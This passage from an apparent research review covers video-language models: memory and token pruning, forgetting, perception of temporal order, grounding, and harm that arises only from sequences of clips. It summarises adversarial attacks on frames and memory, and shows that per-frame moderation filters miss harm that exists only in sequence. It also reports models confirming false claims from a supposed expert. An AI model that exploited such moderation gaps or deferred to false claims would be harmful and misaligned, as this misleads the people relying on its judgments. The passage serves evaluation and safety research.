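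Wang's and Gu's results are harder to reconcile by looking at which tokens were removed. Gu and colleagues measure a token's connection to the text by the attention it receives from the text, and they keep the tokens that receive the most. Several of the methods that Wang and colleagues found harmful select tokens in nearly the same way. Yet Wang and colleagues treat the discarded tokens as a protective background, while Gu and colleagues treat them as a source of confusion.

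The depth at which the model discards tokens might explain the difference. Gu and colleagues obtained their largest gains near the middle of Qwen's 28 layers, after the text tokens had absorbed much of the image. Zhang and colleagues pruned at the second layer, as is common for one of these methods. But Wang and Gu also used different models and benchmarks. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to prune one model at several depths and measure both wrong answers and harmful ones.

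### From still images to video

The ranking weakness probably carries over to video, since many video models use the same procedure of scoring tokens and keeping the best. The sizes of the effects may not. Video repeats itself, so a token that the model drops from one frame may survive in the next. If an object appears in four frames and its token has an independent 20% chance of surviving in each, the chance that at least one survives is

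1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

In reality, neighbouring frames look alike and receive similar scores, and an attacker may alter all of them. Repetition would then help much less.

When tokens from different moments in a video share limited memory, a busy scene can also push out an earlier one, which cannot happen with a single image. Song and colleagues tested this by joining six ten-second video clips of different actions and inserting a 20-second segment after the third. After the stream ended, they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B which of five actions each clip had shown, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

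The model, with a memory of eight seconds, answered 79.4% of the questions correctly when the inserted segment was calm footage. The researchers then added captions, a news ticker and a clock to the same footage. Accuracy fell to 58.3%, and the segment took up 84% of the memory. Nothing else in the video had changed, so the added text must have caused the drop. When the researchers limited how much memory any ten-second stretch could occupy, accuracy with the captions rose to 85.0%.

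Nobody designed these captions as an attack, and many broadcasts and social media videos contain similar ones. However, the 58.3% result depends on a rule that scores tokens by the size of their stored values. A rule based on attention gave only 45.6% even with calm footage, although the same rule reached 75.0% on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A developer therefore cannot assume that a memory that works well in one model will work in another.

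### What long-video and streaming models forget

Researchers measure forgetting by asking about the same kind of event after different delays. The answer must still be correct when the question is asked. If a man has moved a wallet and the model gives its old location, the error does not show that the model forgot that location. *EGOSTREAM* (2026) therefore delays each question only for as long as its answer stays valid.

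Sliding windows produce the clearest losses. *MemInStream* (2026) tested AURA, a model that receives only about the last 30 seconds of video. When the evidence was 30 to 60 seconds old instead of 10 to 30, its accuracy fell from 36.6% to 18.0% in one comparison and from 56.1% to 30.0% in another. *LiveStarPro* (2026) found that the accuracy of sliding-window models fell toward chance once the evidence had left the window.

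A separate memory helps, but the gains vary by task. In *MemInStream*, adding a memory while keeping the recent frames the same raised JoyAI-VL-Interaction's accuracy from 28.6% to 43.9% on questions about things that change over time. On questions about context, accuracy rose only from 26.9% to 29.7%. *RIVER* (2026) reports that memory modules made the decline in accuracy over time 12% less steep. One model in that test, Flash-VStream, had similar but modest accuracy at every delay. Steady accuracy can mean that a model retains everything it learned, or that it learned little to begin with.

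*ReMem* (2026) tested fixed-size memories by hiding relevant visual information in increasing amounts of irrelevant material. Accuracy fell as the irrelevant material grew, and the paper concludes that newer input dilutes or overwrites older input. The decline alone does not prove this, because a model also has more chances to get confused when there is more material.

Song and colleagues can separate the two explanations better because they also ran a model that kept everything. In 200-second streams with the captioned segment, the model with full memory correctly answered 73.3% of questions about clips more than 100 seconds old. With the eight-second memory and attention-based scoring, it answered 20.8%, about the same as guessing. Most of that loss must come from the discarded tokens. With the rule based on stored values, however, the model did better on older clips, answering 51.7% of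 questions about clips more than 100 seconds old but only 36.7% about clips from the last 40 seconds.

*SLVMBench* (2026) showed models a tutorial, then unrelated footage, and then a task that required what the tutorial had taught. The open model video-SALMONN 2+ became much less accurate after 30 minutes of unrelated footage. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed fairly stable for the first hour but had declined sharply by two hours.

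*EgoProbe* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) extended the delay to more than five days, using recordings from wearable cameras. It tested nine streaming models on four-option questions, so guessing would score 25%.

| Delay between event and question | Range of accuracy across nine models |
|---|---|
| Under 3 minutes | 45% to 54% |
| 3 to 30 minutes | 45% to 55% |
| 30 minutes to 12 hours | 39% to 48% |
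| 12 hours or more | 28% to 40% |

All nine models did worst when the delay was 12 hours or more. Their scores at this delay are all whole percentages, which suggests that there were only about 100 questions, so the weakest models' results may not differ from guessing. But the models already got about half of the questions wrong after less than three minutes, and forgetting over hours cannot explain those errors.

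Results on the same benchmark also suggest that models can retain an event but confuse it with a similar one. When a recording contained at least three similar events with different answers, the models gave an answer that belonged to one of those events in 61% to 67% of cases, compared with 53% for random guessing. The model VST correctly confirmed that the general kind of event had happened in 95% of dialogues, but it answered both that question and the follow-up about a specific occasion correctly in only 34%. Such a model might correctly report that a man had reached into a backpack but not which backpack.

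Larger models also had these problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, which received frames sampled from the whole recording up to the question, correctly answered 55.3% of the questions without similar events, and Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered 51.1%. Both models have newer versions, and neither had to maintain a streaming memory. Their errors could come from frames they never received or from weak recognition, as well as from poor recall.

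High scores on general streaming benchmarks are only limited evidence of memory. *DeltaS* (2026) found that some methods had higher overall scores than a model with the complete history, even though that model was better at recalling past episodes and identifying sequences of actions. Many questions in such benchmarks are about what has just happened, so a model can score well after discarding most of the video.

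### Whether one altered frame affects the whole answer

If averaging weakens the signal from real events, it should also weaken the signal from an attacker's changes to a single frame. The size of the effect depends on how the model combines frames.

Many video classifiers of around 2018 used recurrent networks, which process frames in order and carry a running summary from each frame to the next. In a simple version, the summary after frame t is

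h(t) = a · h(t − 1) + x(t)

Here x(t) describes the new frame, and a, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old summary remains. A change of size δ in one frame adds aᵐ · δ to the summary m frames later. If a is 0.95, 36% of the change remains after 20 frames, but if a is 0.5, only about a millionth does. One altered frame can therefore affect everything after it if the network retains information for long enough.

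In a model that averages k frames, a change of size δ to one frame shrinks to δ/k. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *VIDDoS* that such averaging makes attacks designed for still images ineffective on video. They tested attacks that slow a model's responses, and one adapted from still images barely lengthened LLaVA-NeXT-Video's answers. But this attack altered every sampled frame, so its failure does not show that averaging diluted a change to one frame. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *CAVALRY-V* that an attacker who alters only a few frames may simply miss the ones the model samples.

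Tokens that remain separate after compression do not have to shrink to an equal share. The language model combines them by attention, which gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. Suppose there is one token for each of 32 frames, and one of them scores g points higher than the rest. Its weight is

eᵍ ÷ (eᵍ + 31)

One token among 32 receives 3% of the attention if all the scores are equal, 39% if its score is three points higher than the rest, and 83% if it is five points higher. An ordinary harmful frame among 31 harmless ones might therefore receive little weight, while a frame designed to attract attention could dominate the answer.

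A discarded frame can still influence the model. The language model computes the cached results for each token partly from earlier tokens, so traces of an altered frame can remain in the cache. Song and colleagues cite work by Dobre and colleagues in which an adversarial image continued to affect a model after the image had left the model's context.

One part of a video can affect a model's answers about another part even when the model keeps the whole video in memory. In Song and colleagues' most demanding test, an attacker chose which ordinary footage to insert after the first three clips. Accuracy on questions about those clips fell from 86.7% to 64.4% in a model that kept every token of the stream, so a larger memory would not have prevented these errors.

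## Whether models perceive order, motion and the time of events

A model can receive and retain every important frame of an incident and still describe it wrongly. Suppose a warehouse camera films a worker falling off a ladder, then a colleague running over and grabbing his arm to help him up. If the model places the grab before the fall, it may report that the colleague pulled the worker down.

To produce a correct report, the model must put events in the right order, with the fall before the grip. It must also perceive motion, since a single frame of a man halfway up a ladder doesn't show whether he is climbing or coming down. Finally, it must state when the fall happened so that a supervisor can find it in a long recording. Researchers call this ability temporal grounding.

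To test order, researchers ask which of two events came first, or they rearrange the events and check whether the answer changes. To test motion, they play clips backward, or they hide a shape in visual noise so that it is visible only while it moves. In a grounding test, the model gives a start and an end time, and the researchers compare this interval with one that people have marked:

overlap score = time in both intervals ÷ time in at least one of them

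If the accident lasts from second 40 to second 50 and the model answers 44 to 54, the intervals share six seconds and together span 14, so the score is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43. Benchmarks often require at least 0.5, so this answer would count as wrong, although it would take the supervisor straight to the accident. The same timing error lowers the score more when the event is short. If a fall lasts two seconds and the model gives the right length but starts one second late, the score is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. A model that receives one frame every eight seconds could time a fall that closely only by luck.

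### Why many video questions do not require the video

A high score on a video benchmark is weak evidence that a model followed the events, because models can sometimes answer from a single frame or by guessing. One frame with a knife and an onion may be enough to tell what a cook is doing. If the question is what the cook does after cracking the eggs, "whisks them" is a good guess even without the video. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models did well on video questions through shortcuts like these.

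A simple way to check whether a model perceives order is to shuffle the frames. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) tested models on standard benchmark videos with the frames in their original order, shuffled, and reversed. Accuracy fell little or not at all, according to the summary in *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025).

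There are two possible reasons for this. Let q be the share of questions in a benchmark that depend on order, a the model's accuracy on those questions with the frames in order, and g its accuracy on them after shuffling. The total accuracy then falls by

q · (a − g)

Suppose 10% of the questions depend on order, and shuffling the frames cuts the model's accuracy on them from 70% to 25%. Total accuracy falls by only 4.5 points, even though the model followed the order well. A model that ignores order is equally accurate with shuffled frames, so its accuracy doesn't fall at all. A small drop can therefore occur either because few of the benchmark's questions depend on order or because the model makes little use of it.

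Newer benchmarks try to block the shortcuts in different ways. TVBench offers answer options that all fit the scene, so the model has to identify, for example, which of two actions came first. Vinoground pairs two short videos with two captions that use the same words in a different order. TOMATO aims for questions that models should answer better when they see several frames and worse when the frames are out of order. SpookyBench goes furthest by hiding words and shapes in noise, so that no single frame contains anything to recognise. People can read these videos easily, but the models in the original 2025 study could not.

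In arrow-of-time tests, a model watches a clip and decides whether it is playing forward or backward. Every clip appears once in each direction, so a model that ignores frame order cannot tell the two versions apart and scores 50% on average.

Models did badly on most of these benchmarks at launch, but those scores soon went out of date. On TVBench, where guessing gives 33.3%, *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 39.9% for GPT-4o (2024) and 62.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). Both models have several successors, so even the higher score may understate what current models can do.

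### What happens when frames change places

Wang and colleagues included a frame-disruption test in their trustworthiness benchmark. They took 200 videos from MVBench, a general video benchmark, and dropped or shuffled frames with a probability of 0.2. Accuracy did not change for the Gemini 1.5 models. It fell by 0.2 points for Video-ChatGPT-7B, by 0.8 points for VideoLLaMA3-7B and by noticeably more for the Claude models. It rose by 1.65 points for the Oryx models and 3.2 points for ShareGPT4Video-8B.

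These small changes are poor evidence of temporal understanding. Han and colleagues use MVBench as a control because its questions depend little on time. With 200 videos, a gain of 3.2 points is about six answers, which could be chance. If the probability of 0.2 applies to whole videos, four in five videos stayed intact, which would shrink any effect to a fifth. Video-ChatGPT-7B also had little accuracy to lose, since it answered only 1% of questions correctly in another test that used MVBench videos.

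The drop for the Claude models may be a better sign than robustness, and Wang and colleagues suggest that these models may rely more on temporal understanding. They also found that models with high temporal robustness tended to score low on truthfulness, which includes understanding sequences of events. That would be expected if many of the "robust" models were ignoring the order.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CIRCUITPROBE*, selected their questions more carefully. They used the STAR benchmark and removed questions that a model could answer from a single frame or from common sense. Some of the remaining questions are about what a person did with an object, and others are about the order of actions. The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly at first, then changed the order of the frames and measured how many answers stayed the same.

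| Model | Frames reversed | Nearby frames swapped | All frames shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, trained on images | 53.6% | 97.4% | 82.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, trained on video | 54.4% | 97.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 79.4% | 89.6% | 89.1% |

Zhang and colleagues describe higher numbers as better stability, but for questions about sequence, higher numbers often mean more wrong answers. If a person puts down a towel and then opens a door, the correct answer to "What happened after the person put down the towel?" changes when the clip runs backward. Qwen2.5-VL kept its original answer to 77.3% of the sequence questions after reversal, so it was probably wrong about many of the reversed clips.

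The two LLaVA-OneVision models seem to use the order more. Reversal changed nearly half of their answers, while shuffling changed about a fifth. A model that tracks the order of events should show this difference, because reversal puts every pair of events in the wrong order, while shuffling leaves about half of them in the right order. But the video-trained model's answers about objects, which should depend less on order, changed at least as often as its answers about sequences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models give more weight to recent frames. Reversal would then change the answer by moving the first frames to the end, even if the model did not track the order of events.

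The researchers also traced which words the language model associated with one position in the picture as a person stood up. Words related to sitting persisted after the person had begun to rise, and words related to standing replaced them only gradually. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models mostly collect descriptions of individual frames and do not represent the change from one state to the next. This fits the finding that the image-trained and video-trained models had nearly identical results, since training on video apparently did little to make the model sensitive to order.

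### Telling forward from backward

Reversed clips give the clearest comparison between models and people. Matta and colleagues took three-second clips from an earlier psychological study, in which ten participants had judged the direction of 360 clips, each played forwards and backwards. They kept the 212 clips that show processes people recognise as irreversible, such as falling, exploding or cutting something up, which made 424 videos. People judged 89.2% of these correctly, while GPT-4.1, the best model with the standard set-up, judged 60.1% correctly.

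Accuracy alone hides how lopsided the answers were. Matta and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine missed clips and false alarms for each direction. Since the test has equally many clips in both directions, these scores show how many of each the model recognised. If A is the total accuracy and r the share of reversed clips that the model recognises, then

F1 for reversed clips = r ÷ (r + 1 − A)

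For GPT-5, F1 is 0.268 and A is 0.561, so r is about 0.16. The same calculation for the others gives the following shares.

| | Accuracy | Forward clips recognised | Reversed clips recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89% | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 66% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 77% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 96% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 90% | 16% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50% | 100% | 0% |

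GPT-5 judged about five out of six reversed clips to be playing forward. People also lean toward "forward". In the original study, which included ambiguous movements such as waving back and forth, they misjudged 39% of the reversed clips and only 9% of the forward ones. The selection of clips makes people look more accurate than they are, but they still did far better on the selected clips than any of the models.

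Sparse sampling does not explain the gap. GPT-4.1 scored 57.3% with two frames per second and 60.6% with all 30 frames per second. More reasoning did not help either. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.1% with little reasoning and 58.7% with a lot, a difference that could be due to chance. Matta and colleagues also trained two smaller Qwen models on up to 5,000 labelled examples. The models then answered "backward" more often, but their accuracy remained at about 50%.

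To find the stage at which direction gets lost, Han and colleagues trained small classifiers to identify it from the output of different visual encoders. On Matta and colleagues' clips, the classifiers scored 49.5% to 50.7% with encoders that process frames individually, no better than guessing. They scored up to 88.8% with V-JEPA, which processes many frames together, about the same as people.

But a good encoder is not enough. InternVideo2, another encoder that compares frames, scored 81.1% in its first version but 49.5% after its developers trained it further to match videos with captions. A complete model built on InternVideo2 also scored 50.0%. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the projector. Accuracy stayed near chance with a common type of projector that uses learned queries.

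They then compared two simpler projectors that each passed on 256 tokens. One kept all 16 moments with 16 tokens each, and the other merged them into four moments with 64 tokens each. The first reached 92.0% accuracy and the second 78.8%. With 1,024 tokens, the gap narrowed to 95.1% against 91.8%. For this task, merging across time reduced accuracy more than losing detail within each frame did, at least when tokens were scarce. Their best complete model reached 98.1%, well above the human score.

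That result shows that nothing about language models in general prevents them from telling forward clips from reversed ones, but the model was trained specifically on such clips, so ordinary models may still lack the ability. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* that encoders can pick up direction even without labels for it. They reversed 1,738 clips of hand movements and checked whether a classifier's answer changed to the opposite action, such as pushing to pulling. Their score combines the share of such changes with how far the encoder's output moves. V-JEPA models, which learn by predicting missing parts of a video, scored 2.4 times as high as one competitor and nine times as high as another.

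Researchers disagree about whether direction can be read from the visual encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Sethuraman and colleagues read it with 73.1% accuracy from the encoder, 66% to 68% from early layers of the language model, and only 51% to 53% from late layers. They conclude that the model registers the direction but learned expectations later override it. Han and colleagues, however, got only 50.7% from the same encoder.

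The design of the classifiers probably explains the difference. Han and colleagues' classifier takes a weighted average of all tokens and ignores their sequence, so it works only if the tokens themselves carry the direction. Sethuraman and colleagues' classifier receives the frames in sequence and can work out the direction by comparing them. They also found no attention between different moments in any of the encoder's 32 layers, which supports this explanation. The encoder seems to pass on the information needed to compute the direction without computing it. The decline within the language model is still interesting, but those classifiers read only the last visual token, and the information may have moved to another position.

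### The REVEAL stress tests

Arrow-of-time clips test one narrow skill. REVEAL, a benchmark by Sethuraman and colleagues, tests a wider range with five groups of tests in which the obvious guess is wrong. They ran it on 12 models, but did not run every test on every model. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which usually scored highest, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-nano | Guessing |
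|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the camera movement | 98% | 24.3% | 13.7% | 16.7% |
| Keep a correct answer when frames are partly masked | 97% | 11% | 35% | – |
| Reject a false claim about the order of events | 96.2% | 81.4% | 43.9% | 50% |
| Answer questions about rearranged cooking steps | 94.9% | 69.1% | 24.5% | – |
| Notice shuffled frames, mixed scenes or cuts | 97.0% | 30.6% | 9.3% | – |
| Choose the right sequence when a step is missing | 82% | 70% | 64% | 25% |

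In the camera test, the picture pans, tilts or zooms while the scene stays still. Four of eight models did no better than guessing. They also struggled to recognise lane changes in footage from moving cars, and tended to answer that the car had stayed in its lane. A model with this weakness may confuse a moving camera with a moving scene.

The masking test measures whether models can combine frames. Sethuraman and colleagues replaced each frame with four copies, each showing a different fifth or so of the picture in narrow strips. People merge the strips without effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on questions about time fell from 74% to 8%, even at 24 frames per second. With accuracy that low, the model was probably choosing "cannot determine", one of the options, much of the time. For a safety system, that would be a better mistake than a confident wrong answer.

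To test whether time was the problem, the researchers cut still images into quarters and showed the quarters either one after another or together in a grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% with the sequence and 76% with the grid, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4% and 48%. People scored 84% and 96%. The grid is a good static control because it contains the same visual evidence as the sequence. But it also restores an ordinary picture, while a series of partial pictures is unlike most video, so some of the gap may come from how unfamiliar the sequence is. The researchers' claim that the control rules this out is too strong.

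The remaining tests use videos that depart from the usual course of events. In one, the researchers rearranged the steps of cooking videos, so that serving might come before cooking, and asked about the first step, the last step or the whole sequence. Across this test and two versions with blank or unrelated videos, 56% to 70% of the models' errors matched the order a recipe would suggest, compared with 2.6% of people's errors. When the video was completely black for ten seconds, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly declined to choose a step in only 9.3% of cases.

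The researchers also inserted anomalies into videos of everyday life. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed 91.3% of the spatial ones, such as an added object or a change of colour, but only 30.6% of the temporal ones. Detection of spatial anomalies rose from 19.3% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 56.2% in the 72-billion-parameter version, but detection of temporal anomalies stayed just below 3%. Frame sampling is unlikely to explain so many misses, although some anomalies could have fallen between the sampled frames.

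Performance also depended on the task. When the researchers cut a step out of a video, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct sequence from four options in 70% of cases. When it had to summarise the same kind of video, it correctly left out the missing step in only 38% of cases, compared with 78% for people. Anyone relying on a model's summary may therefore read about an event that usually happens at that point but did not happen this time.

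REVEAL supports the view that models rely heavily on expectations, but its exact numbers may be unreliable. Sethuraman and colleagues did not run the temporal tests with a single frame, which would have shown how much the models gained from the rest of the video. They report no margins of error, and some test sets are small. The missing-steps test, for example, has 100 videos. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the free-text answers and gave full credit for partly correct ones in the anomaly test. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, the gap between the results for spatial and temporal anomalies is too large and consistent for these problems to fully explain.

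### When the model says it happened

A model that recognises an event may still be unable to identify when it happened. Cao and colleagues published nine examples in which a model reported the inserted harm and gave its start and end times. They judge all nine time ranges to be wrong, and four lie entirely beyond the end of the video. In one, a person hits someone between 1:15 and 1:19 of a 2:39 video, but the model placed the event at 102:58 to 103:04.

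The overlap score is slightly more lenient. For the three brief events, all the answers score zero. In the other six examples, the harm was visible from start to finish, so any time span within the video is partly right. One answer covered the first 60 seconds of a 107-second video, which scores 0.56 and would pass the usual threshold. The other five score below 0.2.

The impossible times may partly be a formatting error. If they were meant as seconds and hundredths of a second, all four ranges would fall inside their videos. The answer of 102:58 would then be 102.58 seconds, still more than 20 seconds after the blow. Cao and colleagues blame sparse sampling, but there may be a simpler reason. A model that receives only pictures has no information about how far apart they are or how long the video lasts, unless the application supplies it. Without that information, the model could put the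 events in the right order and still give made-up times.

Nine examples are too few to show how often this happens, and they come from older open models. Han and colleagues list a score for GPT-4o, a stronger model, of 25.0% on the part of TVBench that tests roughly when an action takes place, which is the same as guessing would give.

Another way to test grounding is to ask about the same event twice in different words. If a model places the fall at 40 to 50 seconds when the question mentions "the accident", it should give the same interval when the question mentions "the man coming off the ladder". The overlap score can compare the two answers with each other, so nobody has to mark the correct interval first. Jung, Xiao and colleagues took this approach in *On the Consistency of Video Large Language Models in Temporal Comprehension* (2025) and found that models often contradicted their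 first answer when the video, the form of the task or the wording of the query changed. Telling the models to be consistent did not reliably fix this, but training them for consistency helped.

Reliable grounding requires consistent answers, but consistency does not prove it, because a model that always answers "the first ten seconds" is also consistent. Disagreement is more informative, because if an event happened only once and two answers give intervals that do not overlap, at least one must be wrong.

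### Misjudging an incident without an attacker

Nobody has tampered with the warehouse video. The supervisor wants to know whether the worker fell and then received help, or whether a colleague grabbed him and made him fall. Both sequences look normal, whereas most arrow-of-time clips break the laws of physics when reversed. A model could learn to spot snow rising back onto a roof and still fail to tell whether the fall or the grab came first.

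Han and colleagues' results suggest that telling whether a clip runs backwards and identifying the sequence of actions are largely separate skills. Training their models on reversed clips raised accuracy in the arrow-of-time test by 29 to 47 points. On TVBench questions about the sequence of actions, where guessing gives 50%, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 4.1. The best of their models reached 73.9% on these questions and GPT-4o reached 59.3%, so a supervisor who relied on either would often get the wrong sequence.

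The wording of the supervisor's question can make this worse. In REVEAL's test of false claims, a supposed expert stated something untrue about the video and asked the model to confirm it. When the claim reversed the order of events, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected it in 81.4% of cases, but the other ten models did so in only 26% to 44%. Random answers would have rejected half. The test included no true claims for comparison, so the models may have been agreeing with everything rather than deferring to the expert. Either way, if the warehouse supervisor already suspects the colleague and asks whether he grabbed the worker before the fall, most of these models would probably say yes.

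Without a leading question, a model that relies on expectations tends to report the more common sequence. Suppose 95 of 100 such scenes are accidents followed by help and five are assaults. A model that always puts the fall first would be right 95% of the time but would miss every assault.

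## Harm that exists only in the sequence

The three shots that imply a theft on a train are each harmless alone, and a viewer might suspect the theft with the shots in almost any order. In other videos, the harm depends on the order. For example, a shot of a man drinking several beers in a bar, followed by a shot of him driving away, shows drink-driving. If the driving shot comes first, the man drives to a bar and then drinks, and a moderator has no reason to object.

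Sequence-dependent harm is harmful meaning carried by the order or combination of segments that are each harmless alone. Let S(X) be 1 if a video or segment X is harmful and 0 if it is not. A video V made up of the segments V₁ to Vₖ contains this kind of harm if

S(V₁) = S(V₂) = … = S(Vₖ) = 0 and S(V) = 1

Neither a brief shot of a punch nor a violent clip that plays in a corner of the picture throughout qualifies, because S is 1 for the segment that contains the punch and for every segment of the video with the clip. The result also depends on how the video is divided. If one segment contains both the bar and the drive, that segment is harmful on its own, so a test has to specify what counts as a segment.

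The definition also covers harm that does not depend on order. Suppose a video shows pupils from a rival school eating lunch and then cuts to pigs at a trough. Each shot is harmless on its own, but together, in either order, they compare the pupils to pigs.

### The same face next to different shots

Film editors have used this effect for a century. In the best-known demonstration, the Soviet filmmaker Lev Kuleshov paired one shot of an actor's expressionless face with three scenes: soup, a child at play, and a woman's body in a coffin. His collaborator Vsevolod Pudovkin reported that audiences saw thoughtfulness, happiness or sorrow in the same face, depending on the scene. Accounts of the experiment differ, and no footage survives.

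Later attempts to reproduce the Kuleshov effect had mixed results. In *An examination of the Kuleshov effect using still photographs*, Mullennix, Barber and Cory (2019) showed 44 students pairs of photographs, each a scene followed by a neutral face. The students more often called the face happy after a pleasant scene and sad or fearful after an unpleasant one, so a neighbouring picture can change what people see in a face even when nothing moves.

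*Context shapes evaluation of emotional valence, not emotional categorization* (Szaszkó and Loebus, 2026) found a much weaker effect. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive), its 32 participants rated neutral faces 3.98 on average after positive pictures and 3.87 after negative ones. The pictures did not change which emotion the participants named. The actors looked straight into the camera, and the participants rated each picture before they saw the face, so they had little reason to think the actor was reacting to the picture.

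A viewer may have to assume that two shots belong together before one can change the meaning of the other. If a shot of pigs is meant to insult the people in the shot before it, a viewer who took the pigs for the start of a new item would not notice the insult.

### Testing models on harmless parts

*Distributed Implicit Harm* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this kind of harm, made up of 9,725 short videos. Under the paper's definition, every component of a video is harmless, but some combination of two or more is harmful. In 6,742 of the videos, the components are successive scenes, which the paper calls the temporal axis. In the other 2,983, they are picture and sound, which it calls the cross-modal axis. A cross-modal version of the school video might show only the pupils at lunch while a voice announces feeding time at the zoo.

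AI agents planned the scenes and checked them separately and together, and video generators then produced the clips. To measure false alarms, the researchers used the same process to make harmless videos on the same sensitive topics. People checked all the videos and removed 4.75% of them.

Wang and colleagues then asked 20 participants whether a sample of 144 videos contained anything harmful. One group watched whole videos, and another saw only the separate components in shuffled order.

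| Videos | Called harmful when whole | Called harmful from separate components |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, temporal | 96% | 3% |
| Harmful, cross-modal | 98% | 4% |
| Harmful, from social media | 94% | 6% |
| Harmless, all three sources | 3% to 6% | 3% to 5% |

This is good evidence that the harm lies in the combination. But nobody watched the whole videos with the scenes reordered, so the study doesn't show how many resemble the drink-driving video and how many resemble the school video. Wang and colleagues include analogies and contrasts as well as stories that unfold step by step, so the temporal set probably contains both kinds.

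The researchers tested 38 models. They first gave each model a general moderation request, and then a request that also defined the categories of harm. Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers and counted one as correct only if both the verdict and the reasoning were right. The table shows some results on the temporal set.

| Model | Harmful videos, general request | Harmful videos, categories defined | Harmless videos, general request |
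|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 38.3% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.9% | 44.3% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 14.1% | 13.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2% | 14.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.8% | 18.7% | 100% |
| InternVL3-78B | 1.9% | 1.4% | 98.2% |

Sound did not make the task easier. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest reported scores on the cross-modal set, 22.0% with the general request and 38.9% with the definitions.

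Results on real videos were similar, so the failure is not limited to AI-generated video. Wang and colleagues collected 178 harmful videos and 122 harmless ones on related topics from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Given the general request, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 33% of the videos whose harm was spread over time, and GPT-5.4 detected 12.5%.

### Failing to combine or failing to object

Missing frames do not explain these scores. Accuracy rose sharply as Wang and colleagues increased the number of frames from 2 to 8, then changed by at most 1.7% between 8 and 64. A resolution above 480p did not help either. They conclude that the models perceive the components but fail to combine them. All four models they tested improved when the request included instructions to identify the components, relate them to each other and then assess the result, which supports this conclusion.

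A second possible explanation is that a model interprets the implied message correctly but does not classify it as harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 3.9% of the politically harmful videos with the general request and 54.0% of the same videos when the request defined the categories of harm, so it could find the harmful meaning in about half of them. For GPT-5.4, however, the same definitions raised detection only from 3.3% to 9.2%. The share of missed videos that each explanation accounts for probably varies by model.

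Models do much better when a question indicates that there is something to find. *HarmVideoBench* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models with multiple-choice questions about 1,379 harmful videos, giving them 12 frames and a transcript for each video.

| What the question required | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing something visible or audible | 98.9% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
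| Working out the message of the video | 97.5% | 84.6% | 83.4% |
| Knowing something from outside the video | 96.2% | 65.8% | 63.9% |

The middle row suggests that current models can often combine cues into a message. But it is weak evidence about sequence-dependent harm, because some of these cues may be harmful by themselves, and a model may rule out wrong options without the video. Also, the people were trained annotators who knew the benchmark's rules.

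The last row points to another cause of omissions. A model that has not learned that a gesture is an insult in a certain community cannot recognise the insult, however well it combines the shots. Models may also have a general bias toward classifying videos as harmless. *Beyond the Explicit* (2026) reports such a bias in general-purpose models on short videos with implicit harm.

To address this, Wang and colleagues further trained five versions of Qwen3.5, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on written explanations of how the harm in each video arises. They then used reinforcement learning, with half of the reward based on the quality of the model's explanation and 30% on its verdict. The detection rate rose by more than 60 percentage points in the strongest models, while accuracy on harmless videos held up.

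The training and test videos came from the same process, so part of this gain could come from learning how that process's videos imply harm. But detection also rose sharply on the social media videos, which is better evidence of a general skill. That rise also suggests that ordinary models lack suitable training more than capacity for the task.

### Judging frames and judging whole clips

Services that generate video from text need to check their output. One method that takes little compute is to run an image filter on some of the frames and block the clip if any frame scores too high. Rearranging the frames does not change the highest score among them, so a filter that checks every frame will block both a clip and its shuffled copy or neither.

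In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often an image filter misses harm that a model judging the whole clip would report. They took 123 descriptions of harmful scenes from an existing benchmark and had the open model LTX-Video generate four clips for each. The filter checked eight of the 97 frames in each clip. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then judged the whole clip from eight frames in order. A clip falls into the moderation gap if the filter passes it but Qwen2.5-VL-7B judges it harmful.

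| | Harm in the order of an action | Harm in the linking of innocent elements |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 52 | 71 |
| Descriptions with at least one clip in the gap | 17 (32.7%) | 0 |
| Clips in the gap | 26 of 208 (12.5%) | 0 of 284 |
| Clips in the gap that pass on all 97 frames | 20 of 208 (9.6%) | 0 of 284 |

In six of the 26 clips, the filter would have flagged at least one frame as unsafe if it had checked all 97 frames. The other 20 clips had no frame that it would have flagged, so checking more frames would not have helped.

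The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers set the filter's threshold using only 30 harmless clips. With other plausible thresholds, between 27% and 62% of the action descriptions would have produced a clip in the gap. Clips from four other generators gave rates between 29% and 46%.

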